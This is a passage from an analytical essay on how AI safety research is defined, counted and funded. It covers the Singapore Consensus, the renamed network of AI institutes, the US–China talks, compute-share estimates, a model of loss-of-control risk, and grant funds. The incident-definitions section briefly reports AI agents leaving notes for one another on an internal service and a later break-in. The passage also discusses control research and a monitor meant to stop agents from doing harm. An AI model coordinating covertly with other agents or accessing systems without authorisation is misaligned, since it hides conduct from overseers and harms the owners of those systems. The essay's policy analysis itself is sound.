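Eight researchers from American, Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean institutions planned the document. They based their draft on the first *International AI Safety Report* and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's institute. They sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it through several rounds of written and in-person comments. The contributors included employees of the main American AI companies, professors from Tsinghua University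 in Beijing, and staff of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. All contributed as individuals, so the document does not bind their governments or employers.

Song and colleagues describe the text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", but they do not report a vote or record who disagreed about what. An agenda is easier to agree on than a budget, because a committee can usually satisfy a critic by adding a topic. It is still encouraging that people from rival companies and countries accepted the same list. The organisers think some of the topics are of mutual interest, so competitors can cooperate on them without giving up much.

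The Consensus covers technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and excludes research on AI policy. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI. If the four teams from the earlier example applied to a fund with this scope, the biologists would qualify, since testing for dangerous capabilities is a listed topic. The proof about reward learning would probably qualify if it applied to general-purpose systems. The audit's eligibility would depend on whether the hiring software was built on a general-purpose model. The car engineers would be ineligible, because the 2026 edition gives self-driving cars as an example of what it excludes. Anyone designing a licensing scheme for AI models would also be ineligible, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such proposals as AI safety research.

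The phrase about trustworthiness separates safety research from capabilities research but provides no way to tell them apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots both more trustworthy and more powerful, and the word "merely" seems to allow it to count as safety research. A funder who wanted to exclude projects with large capability spillovers would need a further test.

The 2025 glossary explains 15 terms, including "alignment", "control" and "AI agent", but not "safety", "security" or "capability". Its introduction comes closest to defining safety when it explains "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". This makes security part of safety, whereas Habli and the adversary test treat them as separate. Song and colleagues noticed that researchers were already using "a variety of non-equivalent definitions", so they say their glossary records only their own usage,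 and they do not claim that their definitions are better than others.

That caution probably helped them finish. For example, they define alignment as making AI "meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", without saying whose intentions count. A Chinese official and an American company could both accept this definition while disagreeing about whether a chatbot should obey its user, its developer or the state.

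### From three research areas to four

The 2025 edition divides research into risk assessment, development and control. For an email assistant, risk assessment might measure how often it deletes something important. Development research would cover ways to build an assistant that does this less often, and control research would cover ways to detect and stop a deletion in progress. The areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could belong to either development or control, depending on whether one considers it part of the system.

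Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the text in much the same way, with a steering committee of 14. The contributors now included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, whereas the Chinese contributors in 2025 had come mostly from universities and research institutes. No contributor in either year listed the US government's AI institute as an affiliation, so the document is weak evidence of what the US government would accept.

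The new edition makes societal resilience a fourth area. In 2025 it was a subsection of control, but Bengio and colleagues moved it because a growing number of incidents had shown that developers could not prevent every harm. Resilience research prepares the rest of society for AI failures and misuse. It includes ways to repair software vulnerabilities faster, report serious incidents, and screen orders for synthetic DNA so that someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from a chatbot cannot easily buy the ingredients.

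The change brings the agenda closer to the sociotechnical approach that Lazar and Nelson called for. It also makes policy harder to exclude. Developing a better method of screening DNA orders is technical research, but whether the method prevents harm will depend largely on whether companies have to use it.

Bengio and colleagues also sort the priorities into seven policy areas, though they say the Consensus is "not a policy document". Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the areas include child sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health. This is a much broader range of harms than the Catastrophic Conception covers. But none of the seven areas is bias or discrimination, which Britain dropped when it renamed its institute.

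A companion report on AI agents recommends ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure a person can interrupt it. The glossary gained one term, "open-weight AI model", meaning a model whose weights anyone can download. It kept the warning that its definitions apply only to the report.

### The institutes' network changes its name

The Singapore Consensus is an agreement among experts. Governments have their own forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement (2024), the network said it wanted "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". Its founding members were the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China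 was not a member. The American institute was the first chair, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They did not define AI safety, and they qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". This left each institute free to follow its own government's definition.

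Thirteen months later, after a meeting in San Diego, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. It describes the network as having brought its members together to measure and evaluate the capabilities of advanced AI. The original mission statement covered testing, but also research on risks and ways to reduce them.

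MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* reported that the network had followed the British and American institutes in removing the word. The National (2026) later reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium had become the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and added innovation and adoption to its goals. Governments have sometimes used the new names when describing earlier events. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, about seven months before the American institute took that name.

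The members could all use the word "measurement", but they did not all change their own names. Singapore and Canada still have AI Safety Institutes, and they cooperate with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Can agreement on measurement replace agreement on definitions?

The network has agreed on more since it stopped describing its subject as safety. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight principles that the members share. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and estimate the uncertainty. They should also consider different languages, because a safeguard that works in English may not work in Swahili, and decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs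 in ordinary use, since the two can differ greatly.

The network completed its first guidance document around the time of its meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document explains how to choose benchmarks, how to draw out the level of performance an evaluation calls for, and how to keep results comparable. Comparability matters because two institutes can easily get different scores from the same model. If the Japanese institute gives a model one attempt at each problem and the Kenyan institute gives it ten, the model will look more capable in the Kenyan results.

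Institutes that exchange test results can largely do without a shared definition of safety if they agree on how to test models. Doctors in two countries can compare patients' blood pressure without agreeing on what health is. Similarly, British and American officials can test a model with the same questions about biological weapons, whether they call the work safety, security or standards.

The network's members disagree again, however, when they decide what to measure. They accept that every evaluation needs a clear objective, and a test of whether a model is dangerous has to define danger. But they had not agreed on whether evaluations should start from a risk model (an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm), or on what to measure first when time and money are short. The French institute has since advised evaluators to begin with the decision the results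 are meant to inform. That is sensible, but a government worried about unemployment will have different decisions to make from one worried about bioweapons.

Measurement also works better for capabilities than for safety. The study of 56 benchmarks found that safety benchmarks agree less with one another than capability benchmarks do, so institutes could follow all eight principles and still disagree about which of two models was safer.

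Agreement on measurement helps funders even less, because much safety research involves no measurement. Guidance on benchmarks, for example, will not help a funder decide whether the proof about reward learning is safety research.

### Official vocabularies

Standards bodies and governments have also written vocabularies for AI in general. ISO/IEC 22989, a standard from the two main international standards organisations, defines basic concepts for anyone who works with AI. The EU and the United States published a joint list of terms in 2023 to help their officials work together on AI risks. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined "AI incident" and related terms so governments could record incidents consistently.

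| Vocabulary | What it defines | Who must use it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | General concepts, such as "machine learning" and "robustness" | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU–US list | Terms used in European and American AI policy | Nobody |
| OECD incident definitions | "AI incident", "AI hazard" and related terms | Nobody, unless a government adopts them |
| Singapore Consensus glossary | Terms used in the report | Its own authors |
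| EU AI Act | "AI system", "serious incident" and other legal terms | Companies and authorities covered by the Act |

None of the five defines AI safety research. The OECD's definitions are probably the most useful for cooperation on safety, because they avoid the distinction between safety and security. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, for example to people's health, rights or property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Both definitions apply whether or not there is an adversary, so a Chinese official could translate them without choosing between two meanings of *anquan*.

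The Hugging Face case illustrates the definitions. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another on an internal service in May, they had harmed nobody, so the behaviour was at most a hazard. The July break-in was an incident if one counts unauthorised access to a company's systems as harm to its property or a violation of its rights.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is narrower. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The break-in would less clearly qualify. The EU had a good reason to set a higher threshold, because a company whose AI causes a serious incident may have to report it to the authorities. The OECD could use a broader definition because it was not imposing any duties.

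A definition can affect how dangerous AI seems even if it binds nobody. Zeng and colleagues report that incidents documented by the OECD's incident monitor rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and they take this as evidence that risks are growing quickly. They may be right, but the monitor finds its incidents in news reports, so some of the increase probably comes from journalists writing more about AI.

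### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American administration called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Trump considered the older term "poorly and inaccurately named" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the new one.

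China neither accepted the term nor rejected it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a statement in which China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and suggested that everyone discuss the question further as the technology developed. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that, two days later, a ministry spokesman called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

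The two names usually refer to different things. The Singapore Consensus defines superintelligence as AI that can do any cognitive work "far beyond human level". A dialogue about superintelligence in that sense would not cover an assistant that deletes the wrong emails. The Trump administration uses the term for AI of every kind, which includes the assistant. The difference did little harm because each government knew what the other meant.

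The talks went ahead, and on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would resemble the aims of the institutes' network, which China has not joined. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which he still called "SI", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

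The lack of definitions may matter more from now on. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In an interview reported in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, Trump said they had agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions.

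Two governments can hold talks while using different terms, but to run a warning channel they must know what to warn each other about. If an American company found its agents leaving notes for one another, Washington might regard this as an internal matter, while Beijing might think it should have been told immediately. The military agreement has a similar gap. As Bessent described it, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The two sides would have to decide whether a large cyberattack is a major military action, and whether AI is acting autonomously if an officer has five seconds to approve its choice of target.

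## How much is spent on safety research, and how much should be?

People measure AI safety research by counting papers, researchers, money or compute. Each count depends on which work is classed as safety research, so two honest counts of the same laboratory can differ widely. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety is not directly comparable with a 2024 proposal to spend at least a third of research budgets on it, because one is a share of compute, the other is a share of budgets, and they define safety research differently.

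### Counting papers

ETO's definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. Developers often don't state their intentions, so ETO assumes they don't want anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, a bank presumably doesn't intend its credit-scoring software to discriminate illegally by race. Under this definition, the audit of hiring software from the earlier example and the study of late braking in fog would both count as safety research.

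The side effects have to be direct. An article about how AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government would not count, nor would most work on public policy or privacy-preserving training. ETO also leaves out research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably not qualify.

ETO trained a classifier to apply the definition to a huge number of papers. Staff at CSET first labelled a sample of articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules for guessing whether a paper was about safety, based on keywords and on clues such as the year of publication. It kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 papers a rule picked out were correctly identified. The team used these rules to roughly label a larger set of papers, and trained the classifier on those labels. ETO then ran the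 classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its collection.

ETO describes its numbers as estimates and its definition as deliberately broad. The restriction to English affects comparisons between countries, because it leaves out whatever Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses a narrower definition. It covers all 55,794 papers that three large machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as frontier safety and misalignment, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety. The hiring audit would go under ethics and the fog study probably under reliability, so neither would count.

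On this definition, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 count excludes one of the three conferences, which had not yet taken place. Some of the increase could come from researchers describing similar work differently, since the language model was given only titles and abstracts, but a rise this large is hard to explain by wording alone.

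Interpretability and alignment training make up nearly half of the safety papers. Both overlap with capabilities research, so a stricter judge might exclude many of these papers. Other topics hardly appear, with nine papers on AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and three on biological risk. These numbers partly reflect where people publish, because the count excludes preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts.

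### Counting people and money

Anyone counting safety researchers has to decide how to count people who also do other work. An engineer who spends one day a week on jailbreaks and four making a chatbot faster could count as one safety researcher, a fifth of one, or none.

The conference analysis suggests that counting the staff of organisations known for safety work would miss most of the people who write safety papers. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the analysts' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the analysts could retrieve had one. The analysts think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change the result much. However, many of the other authors may have written one safety paper and then gone back to something else, so counting them all would exaggerate the size of the field.

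Spending is easier to add up than people, but a total in pounds or dollars is hard to compare with a company's percentage. The British government put £100 million into its taskforce in 2023, a large sum for a new public body. Comparing that with Anthropic's 6% would require knowing what Anthropic's safety work cost, including salaries, and deciding whether a government's tests of finished models are the same kind of spending as a company's experiments on new ones.

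Estimates of safety spending depend particularly on how they treat salaries. A laboratory that employs many philosophers to work on safety will seem to care more about it if an outsider looks at safety's share of the payroll rather than its share of the chips.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's estimate covers 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that the company counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted compute as capabilities work if the compute advanced safety and capability equally. This is one reason Anthropic called the figure conservative. The rule is a sensible way to settle ties, but somebody still has to judge whether a project helps safety slightly more than capability.

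Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Soni and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the compute used in research that AI carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case it does not measure safety work. The first reading seems more likely, since BusinessToday also supports it.

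The 6% is a share of research compute, and research is only part of what Anthropic does with its chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on research and development. If the proportion was similar in July, safety research used roughly 3.6% of all the company's compute. A single week may also be unusual. If a large training run was under way, the safety share would be smaller even though safety researchers were doing as much work as usual.

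All of these are the company's own figures. In the September post, Anthropic said it planned to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, where they would monitor measures like this one. They had not checked the July estimate when Anthropic published it.

The nearest comparable figure from another developer is OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which according to Gan committed 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. The 20% was a share of a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold and the pledge stayed the same size, the share would fall to 2%, compared with Anthropic's 6%. The pledge also covered a narrower subject than Anthropic's definition of safety.

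Outsiders can estimate how much compute a company has, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. But to find out how much of that compute went to safety, they would need records of what the chips were doing, and BusinessToday notes that developers have no standard method for measuring this.

### Should a third of the budget go to safety?

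In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. Whether a laboratory meets this target depends heavily on the definition of safety research. A narrow definition covers only work on catastrophic risks that does little to advance capabilities. A middle one covers work on any harm, but counts work that serves safety and capabilities equally as capabilities research, as Anthropic did. A broad one covers everything that makes the laboratory's models less harmful, even if it mainly makes them more useful.

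| Research | $ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training more capable models | 560 | No | No | No |
| Interpretability and oversight | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting customers' data from hackers | 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing bias | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training on human feedback | 150 | No | No | Yes |
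| Reducing factual errors | 100 | No | No | Yes |
| **Share counted as safety** | | **11%** | **19%** | **44%** |
| **Meets a one-third target** | | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

These figures are invented, but each of the three counts would be honest. The phrase "ethical use" in the proposal favors a definition that includes bias. Under that definition, this laboratory would still fall well short of the target unless it could also count human feedback. The percentage also depends on which spending is included in the total. If the laboratory spent another $1,000 million on serving customers, and the target applied to everything it spent, even the broad definition would give only 22%.

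Requiring companies to spend a fixed minimum share on safety would reward safetywashing, because they would meet it by relabelling existing research. The laboratory above could move from 19% to 44% without running a new experiment.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to make this harder. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and what code and data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Anything that improved capabilities at all would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify the report, and ideally the company would face legal penalties for misreporting.

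Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of counting too much as capabilities. They point out that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they reject it, partly because companies would then gain nothing by moving compute to safety research. Dean and Larsen's rule has a milder version of the same problem, since a company that had to limit its capabilities compute might drop a good safety project because of a small spillover into capabilities.

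Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, a cap on capabilities research looks easier to enforce than a small minimum for safety research. In one of their illustrations, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, so auditors could enforce a cap despite the error, but research without capability effects takes only 4%, which is less than the error itself.

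Another objection is that safety researchers could not use so much compute well. According to Infobae, Anthropic says that safety research often needs less compute than training a huge model. If a laboratory had to spend a third of its compute on safety immediately, it might repeat old experiments at a larger scale just to reach the target.

One reply is to set the target in money, which can also pay for people. Another is to let customers use some of the compute. Gan reports that in 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum shares for both customers and safety research whose results outsiders can see. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers receive 51%, so safety researchers would not have to find a use for all the compute taken from capabilities work.

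AI agents may also make it easier to use compute for safety research. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to correct faults in smaller models could run more experiments at once than a team of people could supervise by hand. If the usual reading of Anthropic's 12% is right, safety already makes up a larger share of the company's research done by AI than of its research overall. This suggests that a limit on how much can usefully be spent in 2026 might not last long, at least for work on faults that a benchmark can measure.

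Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would specify when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, rather than fix a share of spending in advance. If research reached that point, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would avoid the burden of a quota if the danger never came. But governments would have to agree on the threshold beforehand, and would still need to know which research was the riskiest. Fist and his colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm.

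### Should the compute come from customers or from research?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers whether a laboratory should take extra compute for safety from customer service or from capabilities research. His model compares the two options by how much each reduces the danger for each unit of service that customers lose.

The model follows one laboratory through a "takeoff period" of 18 months, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At first the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 at a speed

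*v* = *φ*(*F*)√(*xK*),

where *K* is total compute, *x* is the share for capabilities research, and *φ*(*F*) grows because better models do research faster. Because of the square root, halving *x* at the start slows research to about 71% of its previous speed. If the laboratory kept to the lower share, it would reach the end only 4.1 months late, since it would have more chips by the time it reached the later stages.

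The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. In any month it is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)*v*] × exp(−*S*).

Here *h*(*F*) is the danger of having a model of a given capability for a month, and *k*(*F*) is the danger of each step to a more capable one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and as it grows, exp(−*S*) shrinks and reduces both dangers. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). Slower capabilities research therefore exposes people to each model for more months, but it also gives safety researchers more time to learn before the next one arrives.

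A regulator tries to minimise *H* without cutting customers' service over the takeoff period by more than 11.5% or delaying any stage by more than a year. If the compute for safety research comes from customers, they get less service immediately but nothing is delayed. If it comes from capabilities research, customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capabilities research stops and its half of the compute becomes available.

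The result depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95%, and each month of delay costs them a lot. If they can use none of it, their share goes back to 45%, and a delay costs them much less. Gan compares the sources at a point where safety has 14.8% of compute and customers have 35.2%:

| After the takeoff period | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | If research pays | Cheaper source |
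|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 | Research |

Taking compute from customers loses as much value as taking it from capabilities research if customers' share of compute after the takeoff period is 63.5%. Gan values service by the square root of the compute behind it, so at that share, finishing the takeoff period improves the service by √(0.635/0.352) − 1, or about 34%. If finishing would improve it by more than this, the compute should come from customers; if by less, at least some should come from capabilities research.

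With customers paying and the shares held constant, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, when its models are weaker and customers lose less by going without them. Safety knowledge gained early also protects against all later risks. These percentages are outputs of the model, not estimates of the real risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan reads a judgment in that example as meaning that a year's pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%, and he set the productivity of safety research to match. If the initial probability is 25%, the same kind of early spending lowers it to 14%.

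The regulator in the model starts with a fixed limit on what customers can lose, so the model does not show that a third, or any other share, is the right amount. But its formulas can be used to roughly estimate what customers would lose if safety received a third of research compute. With capabilities research still at 50% of all compute, safety would need 25%. Customers would be left with 25% instead of 45%, and would lose about a quarter of the value of their service during the takeoff period. Safety researchers would have five times their original share of compute, but safety knowledge would accumulate only about 62% faster than at the start, because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

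Different assumptions can reverse the result. If capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better source however much compute customers can use afterwards. Anthropic's accounts suggest this may already be true, because at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. But the other 73% includes free users and internal work, so the research share could still be below 64%. The way Gan values service is just as important, and he treats it as a choice rather than something he has measured. If customers gain less from each additional chip than the square root implies, research becomes the better source much more often.

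Gan also considers a regulator who must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. When safety research has no capability spillover, not knowing this adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe at the 11.5% limit, compared with the best choice an informed regulator could make among the fixed shares Gan tested. When there may be a spillover, and customers can use all the freed compute, it can add 5.9 points. The spillover brings better models sooner, so a regulator who knew about it could have required more safety research.

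The model assumes that the regulator can see what each chip is doing and can enforce the shares. In practice, inspectors can more easily tell whether a chip is serving customers than whether the research on it is for safety or capabilities. Without something like Dean and Larsen's audits, a regulator who required a laboratory to move compute from customers to safety research could not be sure that the laboratory hadn't used it to train a better model.

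## Which cross-border funds exist, and how do they work?

The best safety researchers for a government or company to fund may live in another country. The Alignment Project, the British-led fund that supports the disputed work on optimisers, takes applications from anywhere and publishes most of its rules. Other funders have backed a single institute or given computing time instead of money.

### Who pays for the Alignment Project

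Britain's AI Security Institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025. The fund then had £15 million, according to *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's listing of the first call. New backers had brought the total to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first awards.

The public money comes from Britain, Canada and Australia. The other backers listed by the AI Security Institute include philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, some private investors, and the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total. The published totals do not separate cash from computing credits or from investments in companies, so the full amount may not be available as grants.

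### From application to award

To see how the fund works, suppose that the team working on the proof about reward learning in the earlier example consists of a mathematician at a Brazilian university, her doctoral student, and a self-employed programmer in Kenya.

Their proposal first has to fit the call, which covers two questions set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. One is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" even when they attempt them. The other is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The proof addresses the second. The other three teams would probably struggle to fit the call. Biased hiring software and a car that brakes late in fog do not threaten collective security in the intended sense, and in the biologists' test the danger comes from the person using the chatbot rather than from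 a misaligned system.

The call is broader in its methods than in its subject. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would accept work on governance and international relations, and studies of new threats as well as defences. One award went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They plan to study, among other things, what happens when designers can make an AI system forget something, which nobody can do to an employee.

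The mathematician can lead the application because a university employs her. The university counts as an academic institution if it can receive money from Brazil's main research funding agency. Her student can take part but cannot lead unless the university also employs him. The programmer can join as a consultant paid by the university out of the grant. Nationality does not matter, but the institute checks that the university is legally registered and financially sound.

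She then fills in an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the team will deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. The institute's experts check that it passes all five of the fund's criteria. One criterion, "actionability", covers the plan for getting the findings to people who could use them. That may be harder to plan for a proof about idealised machines than for a tool that developers can install.

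The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, about one in eight. The sift may have been hasty. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the deadline was 10 September and applicants would hear the result on 17 September. If AISI kept to that timetable, it sifted more than 100 applications a day.

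The institute assigns each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who provides advice rather than money. For three or four weeks, the sponsor helps the team improve its methods, its budget and its account of how the work would make AI safer. In the mathematician's case, a sponsor might ask which of her assumptions a real language model satisfies, and suggest that the programmer test the weakest one on a small model.

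Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assess the full proposals. The sponsor has no seat on the final panel, because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will tend to favour it. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. In the first round, at most 7.5% of all applications received funding, compared with nearly 60% of those shortlisted (60 of 101).

### What an award includes

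Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the backers may consider larger ones. A grant covers all of a project's eligible costs, such as salaries, travel and software, but not lobbying. The team can also ask for computing credits, or for dedicated hardware if the experiments are too dangerous or sensitive for an ordinary cloud service. The sponsor stays in touch, typically through monthly calls, and the team must submit a final report.

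Some conditions depend on which backer pays. Britain's AI Security Institute recommended projects of four to six months for its own money and six to 24 months for the fund in general, so a proof that needs two years would have to attract another backer. According to the institute's *How to apply*, its funding agreement is standard and non-negotiable, but other funders may set different terms. Companies may receive an investment, in exchange for a share of the business, instead of a grant.

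The university would own whatever the team produced. The Alignment Project would receive a free, worldwide licence to use it, and could pass that right on to others. The licence is non-exclusive, so the team could still give the proof to everybody. This is sensible for safety research, since a method for controlling AI does little good if its owner can stop developers from using it. But the licence does not oblige anybody to publish. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the funding source, and that they should clarify the requirements with their funder before releasing results.

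This may not matter for a proof, which few funders would want to hide. It matters more for a team that expects to find weaknesses in a product sold by one of the backers. That team would want to know before signing whether the backer can delay its paper.

### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first awards, it said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, it had announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

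The institute gave no reason there, but the fund may have run out of money. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as available through the fund. The institute now says it awarded over £27 million in the first round alone. If so, the 60 projects received about £450,000 each on average, and the backers would have to contribute again before the institute could hold another round.

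In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute itself, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Treasury said that the institute would use the money for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems. Some of it could reach researchers abroad as grants, but the description mostly fits the institute's in-house work.

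The gap between rounds makes it harder to attract people from mathematics and economics, who are less likely to move into a new subject for a single grant with nothing to follow it. The institute does have smaller schemes. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad for work on AI safety and security, and an earlier programme supported 20 projects on risks to systems such as financial markets and energy grids.

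### One institute, two governments

LawZero is a non-profit organisation in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. In September 2026, it announced that the Canadian and German governments would give it C$300 million, according to BetaKit. This one organisation would receive several times what the Alignment Project divided among 60 teams.

LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. LawZero had already won an Alignment Project grant for part of the design, in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Another component tracks where information came from and how far to trust it.

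The new money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which small grants could hardly do. If Scientist AI needs a large model of its own, no number of separate £450,000 projects will produce one. But the Alignment Project can succeed even if most of its 60 projects fail. Canada and Germany have taken a greater risk by putting a great deal of money into one research programme led by one man, though his record makes that risk reasonable.

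LawZero says it is a non-profit so that market and government pressures do not compromise its work. Taking C$300 million from two governments will test its independence from government. The Canadian minister for AI, Evan Solomon, welcomed the project as a way of strengthening "sovereign AI capacity" and building AI "on Canadian terms". The governments' interests and LawZero's coincide for now, but they might diverge if, for example, LawZero concluded that Canada should not deploy a Canadian company's system.

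### Gifts of compute

In October 2026, the American chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. It will provide $50 million of this each year for five years, through British cloud companies. The recipients include Imperial College London, a laboratory led by Oxford, and a project led by University College London. They will study the safety and security of AI agents, the models behind them, and robots.

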